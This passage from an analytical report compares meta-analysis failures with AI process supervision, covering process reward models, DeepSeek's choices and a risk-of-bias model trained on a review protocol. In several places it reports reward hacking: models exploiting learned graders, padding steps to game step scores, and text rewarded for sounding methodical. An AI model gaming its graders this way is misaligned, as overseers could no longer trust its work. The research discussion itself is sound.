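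The test behind that result was crude, though. If a meta-analysis gives a relative risk of 0.80 (0.65 to 0.98) and a trial gives 0.85 (0.70 to 1.03), they count as disagreeing because only the first is statistically significant, even though the two results are compatible. The estimates differed significantly for only five of the 40 outcomes, and chance alone would produce about two. One method never found significant benefit where the other found significant harm. Leading journals may also prefer trials that overturn what people believed, which would make agreement look worse than it is.

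The most famous failure is magnesium for heart attacks. *Effects of intravenous magnesium in suspected acute myocardial infarction* (Teo, Yusuf and colleagues, 1991) pooled seven small trials with 1,301 patients and found that magnesium cut the odds of death by 55%. LIMIT-2, a trial of 2,316 patients, then found 24% fewer deaths with magnesium. But in ISIS-4, a trial of 58,050 patients that reported in 1995, 7.64% of those given magnesium died within five weeks, compared with 7.24% of the others. Publication bias is an obvious possible explanation, since a few unpublished trials with poor results could have changed the pooled estimate a great deal.

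Supporters of magnesium replied that ISIS-4 had given it to many patients too late. These patients had often received it after clot-dissolving drugs had restored blood flow, and animal experiments suggested that it had to arrive before then. The objection was reasonable, and the MAGIC trial (2002) tested it by giving 6,213 high-risk patients either early magnesium or a placebo. Within 30 days, 15.3% of the magnesium group and 15.2% of the placebo group had died.

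Large trials can therefore disagree too. LIMIT-2 counted as a large trial by LeLorier's standard, and anyone who treated it as the final answer would have been wrong.

Even with the large trials included, the result could depend on the method of pooling. In a 2007 Cochrane review of magnesium, a method that assumes one true effect gave an odds ratio for death of 0.99 (0.94 to 1.04), whereas one that allows the effect to vary between trials gave 0.66 (0.53 to 0.82). Both methods weight each trial by 1 / (s² + τ²), where s is the trial's standard error and τ² is the variance in true effects between trials, but the first sets τ² to zero. The standard error was about 0.03 for ISIS-4 and might be 0.6 for a small trial. If τ² is zero, ISIS-4 gets about 360 times the weight of the small trial. If τ² is 0.2, it gets less than three times the weight, and a couple of dozen small trials can together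 outweigh it. Both methods are standard, so a reviewer could have chosen either in advance and followed the plan faithfully. The Cochrane reviewers judged that magnesium probably doesn't reduce deaths.

A newer comparison comes from psychology, where groups of laboratories have repeated well-known experiments according to plans registered in advance. *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects* (Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson, 2020) examined 15 effects that had both a meta-analysis and a replication of this kind. The two estimates differed significantly for 12 of them, and on average the meta-analysis gave an effect almost three times as large. *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* (Lewis, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) replied that nobody had yet explained the gap. The replications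 may, for instance, have tested a narrower version of each effect. Reviews of drug trials are probably more reliable, because companies have for years had to register their trials and regulators inspect the data.

### What the published steps made possible

Outsiders found many of these errors because reviewers had shown their work. The ivermectin reviews listed their trials and the deaths in each, so once the Egyptian data were discredited, anyone could remove that trial and recalculate. Critics could not have done this with an expert's unexplained opinion that ivermectin works. They could also check a claim by another team, led by Pierre Kory, that its favourable conclusions held without that trial. *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* reports that the team had added data from three new studies and dropped an old one without saying so. Likewise, before removing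 any trials, Xu and colleagues could exactly reproduce 95% of the meta-analyses they examined.

Checking every step of the reviews would not have revealed the fraud, because the evidence was in the trial's own data file. *Translational stewardship in pandemic therapeutics* (2026) recounts that Lawrence and his colleagues later argued that meta-analyses should not rely on summary figures alone. Reviewers would have to ask for each patient's data, which many trial authors would refuse to share.

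Someone also has to act on an error after finding it. Of the 847 reviews in VITALITY, 324 were published after at least one of their trials had been retracted, when a search of a public database would have revealed the retraction. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only about 5% of reviews issue a correction after a trial they included is retracted.

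## Does checking each step make AI answers more accurate?

A systematic review can go wrong through a slanted question or an invented trial, even if the reviewers carry out each step well. School mathematics avoids both, because the problem supplies the question and the numbers, and someone knows the right answer. The best-known experiments on process supervision therefore use mathematics. They show fairly consistently that checking steps makes the steps sounder, but the effect on the answers is less consistent.

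### How a process reward model scores a solution

A process reward model scores each step of another model's reasoning. To build one, developers collect step-by-step solutions, get a label for each step, and train a language model to predict the label from the problem and the steps so far. The trained model can then score unlabelled solutions.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a problem for such a model. A fraction equals 2/5, and tripling its numerator and then subtracting 7 gives its denominator. What is the numerator? Here are a correct solution and one with a mistake in the fifth step. The scores are invented.

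| Step | Correct solution | Score | Faulty solution | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let the numerator be x | 0.99 | Same | 0.99 |
| 2 | The denominator is 3x − 7 | 0.99 | Same | 0.99 |
| 3 | x / (3x − 7) = 2/5 | 0.98 | Same | 0.98 |
| 4 | 5x = 2(3x − 7) | 0.98 | Same | 0.98 |
| 5 | 5x = 6x − 14 | 0.97 | 5x = 6x − 7 | 0.06 |
| 6 | x = 14 | 0.98 | x = 7 | 0.30 |

Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores to estimate the chance that every step is right, which gives 0.89 for the correct solution and 0.02 for the faulty one. *FunPRM* (2026), which applies process reward models to writing code, reports that many systems average the scores instead. Averaging would raise the faulty solution's score to 0.72, because five good or passable scores offset one very low one.

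The simplest way to use these scores is to have a model write many solutions and keep the one with the highest score. A developer can also use them while the model is writing, by continuing only from the highest-scoring steps, or as rewards in reinforcement learning.

Paying people to label steps is expensive, so developers often automate it. In the method *FunPRM* describes, a model completes the same partial solution several times, and the share of completions that reach the right answer becomes the label. If six of eight do, the label is 0.75. This measures how likely the model is to reach the right answer from that point, not whether the latest step is correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that researchers use the name "process reward model" for both. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) explains that a wrong step gets a high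 label if the model later corrects itself, and a right step gets a low one if the model later makes a mistake.

Automatic labels of this kind also require knowing the final answer, so developers can't produce them for the long-term questions that Stuhlmüller and Byun care about most.

### Two early experiments

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) ran the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback named in their title, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using school word problems. One model trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer. Another learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. Each model then wrote 96 solutions per problem, and a reward model trained on final answers helped pick the best one.

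The first model, which was trained on answers, got 16.6% of the answers wrong, only slightly more than the second model's 14.8%. It also needed far less human writing, with a few characters per question instead of a full solution. But when raters read solutions with correct answers, they found at least one faulty step in 12.4% of the first model's and 4.4% of the second's. The raters often disagreed. The figures are 2.1% and 0.6% if we count only mistakes that both raters saw, and 22.8% and 8.3% if we count mistakes that either saw. The first model does worse by either count, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

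In one problem, the model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. It correctly answered 12, after writing that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are "2 days in a day".

A reward model trained only on final answers matched people's step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier to learn than working out the answer. Using this reward model's scores in training, instead of checking answers directly, cut the share of correct answers with faulty steps from 12.4% to 5.5%. In mathematics, then, training a reward model on final answers can be enough for it to identify faulty steps reasonably well. They warn that this may not carry over to other fields, because a wrong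 step in mathematics seldom leads to a right answer, whereas manipulating a user may well lead to a high satisfaction rating.

Sounder steps also seemed to help the system choose which questions to decline. When a model trained on full solutions declined the 30% of questions whose solutions scored lowest, its error rate on the rest fell from 14.1% to 2.7%, about a fifth of the original rate. The same rule cut the error rate of the model trained on answers only to about a third of its original rate.

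Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, found a clearer benefit for accuracy. They used a stronger model based on GPT-4, harder competition-style problems, and many more labels. People marked steps as positive, negative or neutral, producing PRM800K, a data set of about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. For labeling, they mostly chose wrong solutions that their current process reward model had rated highly, since labels on obvious mistakes would have improved it little. In a smaller test, they estimated that choosing solutions this way made labeling about 2.6 times as efficient.

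On 500 problems kept out of training, the process reward model picked from as many as 1,860 solutions per problem and got 78.2% right. It beat both a reward model trained on final answers and a simple vote for the most common answer, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from for each, it got 72.9% right, compared with 63.8% for the model trained on final answers and 61.3% for voting.

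The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so this comparison alone can't show that step labels made the difference. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using the large process reward model instead of humans to label them, and step labels again gave better results. Labels for whole solutions worked better when they came from the large model than when they came from checking answers, because the large model could reject solutions that reached the right answer by luck.

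But the experiment never trained the model that wrote the solutions. It showed that step labels help select a right answer from many candidates, but didn't test whether they teach a model to reason better. It also counted a solution as right if its final answer was right, so it didn't measure how many of the chosen solutions had sound steps.

### Why DeepSeek set step scores aside

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained the first version of its R1 model mostly by rewarding correct answers, without judging the individual steps. A program compared the model's final answer with the known answer, or ran its code on test cases, and gave a further reward for using the required format. During training, the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

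DeepSeek had tried process reward models too, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives its reasons for dropping them. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Judging whether a step is right is also hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. And a model in training will learn to exploit a trained reward model, which must then be retrained, using a lot of computation. DeepSeek still found process reward models good at ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but not good enough to justify the extra computation in large-scale training. It gives no figures for these attempts and cautions that its failure doesn't prove the approach can't work.

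A codified protocol would help with the first of these difficulties because it already lists the steps. It would not make the steps easier to judge, and a model could still learn to write steps that the judge approves even when they are wrong.

Ten months later, DeepSeek returned to judging reasoning. Many mathematical tasks ask for a proof, so there is no final number to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a grader to read a whole proof, list its faults and score it 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, they rewarded the grader for matching experts' scores. But a grader can correctly give a bad proof a low score while listing faults that aren't there, so they trained a second model to check whether the faults were real and justified the score. The average quality of the grader's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, although the second model also measured that quality.

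Shao and colleagues used this grader to train a model that solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for university students. Human experts marked these proofs, so the results don't depend on the grader's scoring of a model it helped train.

### Wrong steps that pass

Process reward models tend to accept incorrect steps more often than they reject correct ones. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that Qwen-PRM-7B recognised 95% of correct steps but only 31% of incorrect ones. The training data probably contribute to this bias. In PRM800K, 73% of the steps are correct, so a model can do well on the data by usually answering "correct", even though only 14% of the solutions are correct throughout. GenPRM-7B showed the opposite bias, catching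 74% of incorrect steps but accepting only 52% of correct ones.

Passing bad work does more lasting damage than rejecting good work. Suppose a model writes a very large number of solutions, a share p of them are right, and the grader passes every right one along with a share a of the wrong ones. If the system picks at random from those that pass, the chance that its choice is right is

P = p / (p + (1 − p) × a)

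Suppose a grader passes every right solution and 20% of the wrong ones. If half of the model's solutions are right, 83% of those that pass will be right. On a harder problem, where only 10% of the solutions are right, that share falls to 36%, and writing more solutions won't raise it. If a grader instead rejects every wrong solution and half of the right ones, every solution that passes is right, and the only drawback is that the model has to write more of them.

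To make a grader pass fewer wrong steps, Agrawal and colleagues trained it on pairs of steps from the same point in a solution, one correct and one plausible but wrong. On one benchmark, the share of wrong steps that passed fell substantially, from 69% to 47%, but the grader still missed nearly half of the errors.

Data analysis is closer than school algebra to what reviewers do, and graders struggle there too. According to *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), they miss "silent errors", where code runs without an error message but computes the wrong thing. They also mark down harmless exploration, such as a failed first attempt that the model then fixes. Graders did better when they could interact with the data instead of just reading the steps.

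Models can also learn to game step scores. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites studies in which models trained on mathematics began adding correct but useless steps, or writing hardly any steps, without getting more answers right. Adding up the step scores rewards padding, while multiplying them discourages extra steps because each one can only lower the total.

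### How developers use step scores now

Developers may see no need for a trained grader, or reward model, when a program can check the answers. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a language model whose reinforcement learning used only problems that a program could check, to avoid relying on a reward model whose mistakes could outweigh the useful signal.

Step scores are still useful after a model is deployed, because they show where to put extra effort. In *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had small models find their least confident step, keep everything before it and redo the rest. Each model sent each piece of text to a few of its many internal subnetworks, and the confidence score measured how heavily it weighted the ones it selected. Across six tests, this raised average scores by 4.5 to 4.8 points over a single attempt, and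 by 1.2 to 1.9 points over the best rival method. Because a confident step can still be wrong, a mistake made with high confidence would survive.

Another approach, *GPRM* (2026), grades each step only after processing the steps that follow it. It checks whether the step is valid in itself, whether later steps use it reasonably, and whether it still helps answer the original question. The drawback is that a system using GPRM to guide a search has to finish a solution before it can grade an early step.

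Researchers have also applied process reward models to areas such as robotics. But *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists the cost of labels and poor transfer between fields among the main unsolved problems. Both would matter to anyone grading the steps of a medical review.

### Finding the step that fails

Inspecting steps can also help developers improve a system without training it on step scores. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (*Iterated Decomposition*, 2023) did this at Ought, mostly with questions about clinical trials. They started with the method Elicit then used, which picked the most relevant paragraph of a paper and answered from it. They ran it on papers for which they had the right answers, looked through a record of every step to find where wrong answers came from, changed the failing step, and tried again. The table compares the original method with the best version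 on questions set aside for testing.

| Task | Answers tested | Original method | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether the trial used a placebo | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Identify the experiments in a paper | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Identify the groups in each trial | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| Say how well participants kept to the treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Answer questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

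On the question about keeping to the treatment, for example, 80% of the original system's errors were reports that the paper gave no information when it did. The developers could see from the record that in every one of these cases the system had picked a paragraph without the information. When they supplied the right passages by hand, accuracy rose to 77%, so they concentrated on the search step.

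Known answers were essential to this. The developers used them to identify which runs had failed, then used the record of steps to find where. Reppert and colleagues say that they always had the correct answer. Without it, a developer would have had to read every step of every run, including the successful ones.

The placebo task also gives a reason not to assume that expert-like steps make a system accurate. The developers wrote one set of steps to mirror their own reasoning: identify the groups in the trial, describe each, and decide whether any received a placebo. They wrote another that asked what each paragraph implied about a placebo and combined the replies. Almost all the improvement came from the second set. A crude keyword rule, which looked for words such as "open-label" and then "placebo", scored 94% on whether there was a placebo, nearly matching the full system, but only 10%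 on describing the placebo.

Much of the gain came from helping a 2022 model use more than one paragraph of a long paper. Current models can read the whole paper at once, so the same steps would probably help them less.

### Checking claims by rule

A newer experiment replaced the trained grader with fixed rules. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught models to analyse chess positions in a set format. The models named a few candidate moves and stated for each whether it captures a piece or gives check, how play might continue and how likely it is to win. A program could then extract each claim and check it against the rules of chess or the analysis of Stockfish, a strong chess program.

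One version of each model got rewards only for good moves, and another also got rewards for correct claims. The two versions played about equally well. The first model found the best move in 53.4% of positions with move rewards alone and 53.6% with both rewards, and the second model did so in 54.1% and 54.5%. Their written reasoning differed much more. The second model chose the move it had rated highest in 31% of positions with move rewards alone and 98.5% with both. A small model trained on school word problems showed the same pattern. Its accuracy was 76.0% with answer rewards alone and 76.3% when correct claims were rewarded too, while the share of its arithmetic claims that were true rose from 66% to 91%.

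As in the study by Uesato and colleagues, the answers were similarly accurate but the steps were better. Some of this improvement is unsurprising, since the researchers measured several of the things they had rewarded. The improvement also matters only if the written steps are the ones that produced the answer, which needs separate evidence.

Kim and colleagues also trained a version using a language model, GPT-4o-mini, instead of the rules to judge its reasoning. Two other language models then rated the results from 1 to 5, giving the judge-trained version 2.2 and 2.6 overall and the rule-trained version 3.4 and 3.5. The judge-trained model often wrote as if thinking aloud and questioning itself. Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o-mini had rewarded this style as a sign of care, whether or not the claims were true.

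That explanation is plausible but hard to confirm from these ratings, because language models also did the rating and may have preferred the rule-trained model's tidy format. However, in a check of 50 pieces of reasoning, one person's ratings agreed fairly well with those of a third language model. GPT-4o-mini was also a weak judge by current standards. Still, a supervisor who grades how well an AI system seems to follow a protocol runs the same risk of rewarding text that only sounds methodical.

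The rules also added less to the training time, about 3% compared with about 25% for the language-model judge. But they worked because Stockfish provides something close to an answer key for every claim, and few professions have anything comparable.

### Formal proof

Mathematics has the strictest form of step checking. In a formal proof, the author writes the statement and the argument in a precise language such as Lean, and a program called a verifier checks every step by fixed rules. Lean would reject the calculation of the pupil who wrote 17 × 4 = 78 and still reached 408. AI systems can now write formal proofs for research-level mathematics.

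If a verifier that works properly accepts a proof, every step is sound and the conclusion is correct. Small errors can't add up over a long argument, because the verifier accepts no bad steps. DeepSeek's proof grader, by contrast, only made an error less likely, even though it read some proofs 64 times before passing them.

The guarantee covers the statement as someone formalised it, which may not be what they meant. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. Someone who forgets this can prove a theorem in Lean that is false in the sense they intended. A person still has to read the statement and decide whether it expresses the intended claim.

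Few professional steps can be checked like this, because their premises are facts about the world and their rules leave room for judgement. In the iron review, a program could confirm that the four fatigue results pool to −0.38 once the reviewers have chosen a method and entered the data, but it could not confirm that the participants existed or that they didn't guess which tablets they were taking. There is also no rule for how much a poorly described randomisation should lower our trust in a trial.

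A profession can write such a rule, and researchers have trained a model on rules for judging risk of bias. A program could perfectly apply the 20% dropout limit that the physical therapy panel chose, but it can't determine whether 20% is the right limit.

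## What happened when a model was trained on a medical review protocol?

In *Beyond Outcome Verification*, Pronesti, Belz and Hou (2026) trained a small language model to judge the risk of bias in clinical trials by working through a fixed list of questions. A program rewarded the model for each step as well as for the final verdict. They call this a verifiable process reward model because the program compares each step with a stored answer instead of asking another model to grade it. Training made the model far more accurate, but most of the improvement came from rewarding the verdicts. The stored answers are also weaker evidence than the word "verifiable" suggests.

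### The questions and the decision tree

The model was Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion weights. It reads the full report of a trial and considers one type of bias at a time. For each of nine types it has three or four set questions, each with a short list of permitted answers, and it then gives a verdict of low, moderate or high risk. A decision tree says which verdict should follow from the answers. For randomisation, the tree works like this:

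| Question | Answer that settles the verdict | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Does the report describe how the researchers randomised participants? | No | Moderate |
| Was the method really random? | No | High |
| Could anyone predict the sequence? | Yes | Moderate |
| Is an imbalance between the groups at the start likely? | Yes | High |
| (None of the above applies) | | Low |

The verdict comes from the first row that applies. Row one would apply to most of the 18 iron trials and give them "moderate", which corresponds to the iron reviewers' "unclear".

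Because of the order of the rows, a model could follow this tree perfectly and still rate the worse of two trials as safer. If a trial had a predictable sequence and its groups also differed at the start, the third row applies first and the verdict is "moderate". A trial with the same imbalance but an unpredictable sequence gets "high", although it has one fewer fault.

The tree also differs from Cochrane's RoB 2, which Pronesti and colleagues cite as their source. Most of their nine types of bias are headings from Cochrane's older tool. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* that the older tool asks reviewers to judge each type of bias directly, and that RoB 2 was the first to include algorithms for turning answers into verdicts. The reviewers whose verdicts trained the model therefore probably never used a tree like this one.

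### Scoring one answer by hand

The reward for a response adds up points for the steps and for the verdict:

R = Σₜ (aₜ × nₜ + bₜ × lₜ) + v

Here nₜ is 1 if step t addresses the right question, lₜ is 1 if its answer matches the stored answer, and v is 1 if the final verdict matches the reviewers' verdict. The weights aₜ and bₜ set how much each part counts. Pronesti and colleagues don't give values for the weights, so the example below uses 0.5 for every weight.

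The example is a real trial from the paper's data, which tested stem-cell transplants for Crohn's disease, an inflammatory bowel disease. According to the stored answers, the trial report describes a random, unpredictable method of assigning patients to groups, and the groups were balanced. The reviewers judged the risk of bias to be low. Suppose the model gets one of these answers wrong.

| Step | Stored answer | Model's answer | Points for the question | Points for the answer |
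|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation described? | Reported | Reported | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Method | Random | Random | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sequence | Unpredictable | Predictable | 0.5 | 0 |
| Imbalance | None | None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Verdict | Low | Low | – | 1 |

The response earns 4.5 points out of 5, whereas outcome supervision would give it full marks.

But the model has also contradicted itself, since a predictable sequence should lead to "moderate". If it had said "moderate", it would have earned only 3.5 points. The formula has no term for agreement between the steps and the verdict. It encourages agreement only indirectly, by rewarding the steps and the verdict for matching their stored values.

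During training, the model writes 16 responses to the same item. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards. It then makes responses with positive results more likely and the others less likely. Pronesti and colleagues prove that correct reasoning gets a positive result on average and incorrect reasoning gets a negative one.

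The proof assumes that correct reasoning gets a higher reward on average, and the result follows almost immediately from that assumption. Suppose a quarter of the responses reason correctly and average 4.5 points, while the rest average 3.5. The overall average is 3.75, so the correct ones are 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below. The theorem doesn't address the hard question of whether the stored answers really do give sound reasoning a higher reward. It also applies to outcome rewards, which the paper treats as a special case with no steps, so it is not a reason to prefer step rewards.

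### How much the step rewards added

Each item pairs one trial with one type of bias. The model trained on 2,651 items from Cochrane reviews and 774 from RoBBR, a separate collection of risk-of-bias judgements. The main test had 1,846 items from 48 Cochrane reviews. Two further tests used RoBBR items, with 906 from Cochrane reviews and 2,489 from other reviews.

The table gives accuracy, with F1 in brackets. A model gets a high F1 for a verdict only if it finds most of the items that deserve that verdict and rarely gives it to other items. The bracketed scores average F1 over the three verdicts, so a model can't do well by always choosing the most common one.

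| Training | Main test | RoBBR, Cochrane | RoBBR, other reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% (31.6) | 35.8% (34.1) | 36.4% (34.5) |
| Imitating written steps | 45.1% (36.9) | 38.6% (32.4) | 38.3% (31.9) |
| Process reward only | 40.2% (35.3) | not reported | not reported |
| Outcome reward only | 81.5% (70.2) | 63.1% (58.0) | 56.8% (45.1) |
| Both rewards | 87.9% (76.7) | 65.2% (58.5) | 60.7% (47.2) |

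On the main test, the untrained model did about as well as random guessing among three verdicts. Rewarding verdicts alone raised its accuracy by 48.6 percentage points, and adding step rewards raised it by another 6.4. Step rewards without the verdict reward achieved very little.

That last result is surprising because the decision tree turns a complete set of correct answers into a verdict, so a model that had learned the steps should have been able to reach the right verdicts too. Either the model never learned to answer the questions correctly, or its verdicts didn't follow from its answers. Pronesti and colleagues don't say which of these happened, but they conclude that process rewards must be combined with an outcome reward.

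Another version of the training rewarded the model only for addressing the right questions, regardless of its answers. Combined with the outcome reward, this gave 83.1%, 1.6 points more than the outcome reward alone. Rewarding the answers as well added another 4.8 points. So most of the benefit came from the content of the steps, and little from having the model address each question.

The benefit was smaller on the other two tests, where F1 rose by only 0.5 and 2.1 points. The gain in accuracy on the RoBBR items from Cochrane reviews was 19 more correct verdicts out of 906, which could easily be chance. The paper gives a single result for each kind of training and doesn't show how much it would vary if the training were repeated. The abstract mentions only the largest gain in F1 over outcome rewards, 6.5 points on the main test. Pronesti and colleagues kept that figure when they published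 the paper in a conference volume in July 2026.

Still, when Pronesti and colleagues repeated the comparison with a second training algorithm, adding step rewards again raised both accuracy and F1 on all three tests, by 0.5 to 3.5 points. A small benefit therefore seems likely, though its size is uncertain.

The gap between the model's scores of 87.9% on one test and 60.7% on another also needs explaining. Memorised trials are probably not the main reason, because Pronesti, Lorandi and colleagues (2025) say in *Enhancing Study-Level Inference from Clinical Trial Papers via RL-based Numeric Reasoning* that they left every study in the main test out of the main training set. But they did not leave out whole reviews, so the model may have trained on other trials that the same reviewers had rated and picked up those reviewers' habits. Teams often disagree about risk of bias, so a model that has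 learned one team's habits will look less accurate when it is judged against another team's verdicts.

The model trained on the protocol scored 87.9% on the main test. The best model without that training, Llama 3.1 405B, scored 68.4% despite having nearly 60 times as many weights. The smaller model's result is impressive, but the models it was compared with date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since.

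### Rules against learned judges

Pronesti and colleagues also replaced the stored answers with language models that graded each step. With GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, as the grader, accuracy on the main test was 78.2% and F1 was 56.1. With Med-PRM, a process reward model for medical questions, the figures were 76.8% and 53.4.

Both results are worse than the 81.5% and 70.2 from rewarding verdicts alone, although the paper's discussion describes the learned judges as an improvement on that method. On these figures, a supervisor with reliable verdicts would have got better results by ignoring the steps than by having either judge grade them.

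This is reasonable evidence against these two judges, but weaker evidence that rules are better than judges in general. Med-PRM was trained on medical exam questions, not assessments of trials. The rule-based program also had a stored answer for every step, while a judge without those answers has to work them out from the trial report, which is harder.

### Where the stored answers came from

Human reviewers gave the final verdicts, but Llama 3.1 405B wrote the stored answers to the individual questions. Pronesti and colleagues devised those questions, and Cochrane's reviews don't record answers to them. The researchers gave Llama the trial report and the reviewers' verdict, and told it to produce reasoning "to justify the ground truth value".

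Llama therefore worked backwards from the reviewers' verdicts. If the reviewers had rated a trial's randomisation as high risk, it had to find answers that led to "high", even if the reviewers were mistaken. When it wasn't given the verdict, Llama got nearly a third of the main test wrong.

So the program checked whether the trained model gave the same answer as Llama, not whether a trial's sequence was unpredictable. In the chess experiment by Kim and colleagues, a program could check claims against the board, but a trial report may mention "sealed envelopes" and leave the reader to decide whether staff could have opened them.

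This also makes it harder to interpret the gain from step rewards. Llama had the verdicts when it wrote its answers, so the answers contain information about them. A model that learns to answer "non-random" where Llama did is partly learning where the reviewers' verdict was "high". The step rewards may have helped by teaching sound reasoning, or by repeating the outcome signal in more detail. Researchers could separate these explanations by training on answers from people who had not seen the verdicts.

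Two master's students in language processing checked 20 of Llama's sets of answers against the trial reports. They judged every set coherent, every step valid and 96.7% of the answers correct. These results are encouraging, but the students were not experienced reviewers, and even a perfect score on 20 examples is compatible with a true rate as low as about 83%.

### What coherence measures

Pronesti and colleagues also measured coherence, the share of items on which the model's verdict matches the one the decision tree gives for the model's own answers. The example above would count as incoherent because its verdict is "low" even though its sequence is "predictable".

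The model trained with both rewards was coherent on 89.5% of the main test, while three larger models without this training scored between 36.2% and 50.7%. Greater coherence makes the model's work easier to inspect, because a reader who disagrees with the verdict can look for the answer that led to it.

But a model's answers and verdict can be coherent and still be wrong. A model is coherent if it wrongly answers that a trial used a non-random method and then rates the trial "high". It is also coherent if it picks the verdict first and fills in answers to match, as Llama did when it wrote the training data. If Llama's accuracy and coherence scores come from the same responses, the published figures imply that its coherent verdicts were right 53% of the time and its incoherent ones 84%.

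Pronesti and colleagues also give no coherence score for the model trained on verdicts alone, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement came from the step rewards. Kim and colleagues compared training with and without step rewards in chess, and found that the rewards made a very large difference.

There is a further problem with the numbers. According to the coherence table, 75.0% of the trained model's responses were both coherent and correct. Another 10.5% were incoherent. Even if every incoherent response happened to have the right verdict, accuracy could not exceed

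75.0% + 10.5% = 85.5%

Yet the accuracy table gives 87.9% for what should be the same model on the same test. The two tables can't both describe one run. (The paper's text defines the 75.0% differently from its formula, as a share of the coherent responses only, but that would lower the maximum to about 78%.)

The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation, such as two versions of the model or two rounds of testing, but it matters because the gain from step rewards is small. If half of the incoherent responses had the right verdict, accuracy would be about 80%, slightly below the 81.5% achieved with outcome rewards alone.

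The abstract also claims substantial gains in evidence grounding, meaning how well the trial report supports the reasoning. Accuracy, F1 and coherence don't measure this, because none of them compares a reasoning step with the report. Huang and colleagues tried to measure it for other models by comparing the passages a model quoted with those human reviewers quoted. In roughly a third to a half of all cases, the models gave the right verdict but their quotations didn't closely match the reviewers'.

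Huang and colleagues call these "blind guesses", which is too harsh, because their standard required the two quotations to overlap almost completely. For Gemini 3 Flash, the share of blind guesses was 46.5% under a very strict standard and 3.1% under a very loose one, so in most of these cases the model may just have quoted a longer or shorter passage, or another relevant sentence.

### Letting a program apply the rules

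A supervisor can guarantee coherence without training by asking the model only for its answers and using a program to derive the verdict from them. Huang and colleagues tested this with RoB 2's questions and algorithms, and found that the method improved accuracy by 2% to 24%, depending on the model.

Huang and colleagues also measured how well ten models followed the rules unaided on 626 assessments. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, followed the rules on which questions to answer and which to skip 98.9% of the time. But it was consistent at every stage, from the single questions to the overall rating, in only 45.1% of assessments. They describe this as a catastrophic compounding of errors.

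Most of the loss came from one of RoB 2's five areas of bias. The table shows how often Gemini's verdict in each area matched the one its own answers implied.

| Area of bias | Verdict matched the model's answers |
|---|---|
| Randomisation | 95.1% |
| Departures from the intended treatment | 58.5% |
| Missing data | 87.9% |
| Measurement of the outcome | 97.5% |
| Selective reporting | 99.1% |

If the errors were independent, multiplying the five figures would give the share of assessments in which all five verdicts match, which is 47%. The observed share was 46.8%, so the simple formula for a chain of steps works well here. Leaving out the area on departures from treatment raises the product to 81%. Human raters in an earlier study also agreed on that area barely more often than chance would predict, which suggests that its questions or its algorithm are unusually hard to use.

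A program that applies the algorithm would remove all of these inconsistencies but would not correct wrong answers to the questions. The 98.9% figure doesn't reflect wrong answers either, because it measures only whether the model answered the questions it should have.

The 2025 study by Pronesti, Lorandi and colleagues divided the work the same way but used better reference answers, which were the figures human reviewers had extracted for Cochrane's own charts. The model extracted numbers from trial reports, such as how many patients in each group had died, and a program then calculated the effect and decided whether the trial favoured the treatment. A 7-billion-weight model trained to match the Cochrane figures reached the right conclusion for 81.6% of 725 items, up from 69.7% before training.

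The model extracted every number correctly in only 42.2% of items. About a quarter of its extraction errors changed the conclusion, and the rest were too small or too far from the threshold to change it. In this task, a supervisor can define a correct step and measure how much a wrong one affects the conclusion.

### Scoring steps against clinical guidelines

Few medical questions come with a decision tree. *Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) instead checked each step of a model's reasoning against clinical guidelines and medical literature. A clinical guideline mostly describes a disease and how to treat it, whereas a risk-of-bias tool prescribes which questions to ask and in what order.

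A large language model produced the training data for Med-PRM, at a cost of less than $20. It was given exam questions, the correct answers, retrieved documents and another model's solutions, and it marked each step of the solutions right or wrong. Med-PRM, a smaller model, then learned to predict these marks from the question, the documents and the steps. Its score for a whole solution is the lowest score among its steps.

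On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B answered 68.8% correctly with a single attempt. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised this to 74.9%, and weighting the votes by Med-PRM's scores raised it to 78.2%. So nearly two-thirds of the improvement came from unweighted voting, which doesn't require judging the reasoning steps.

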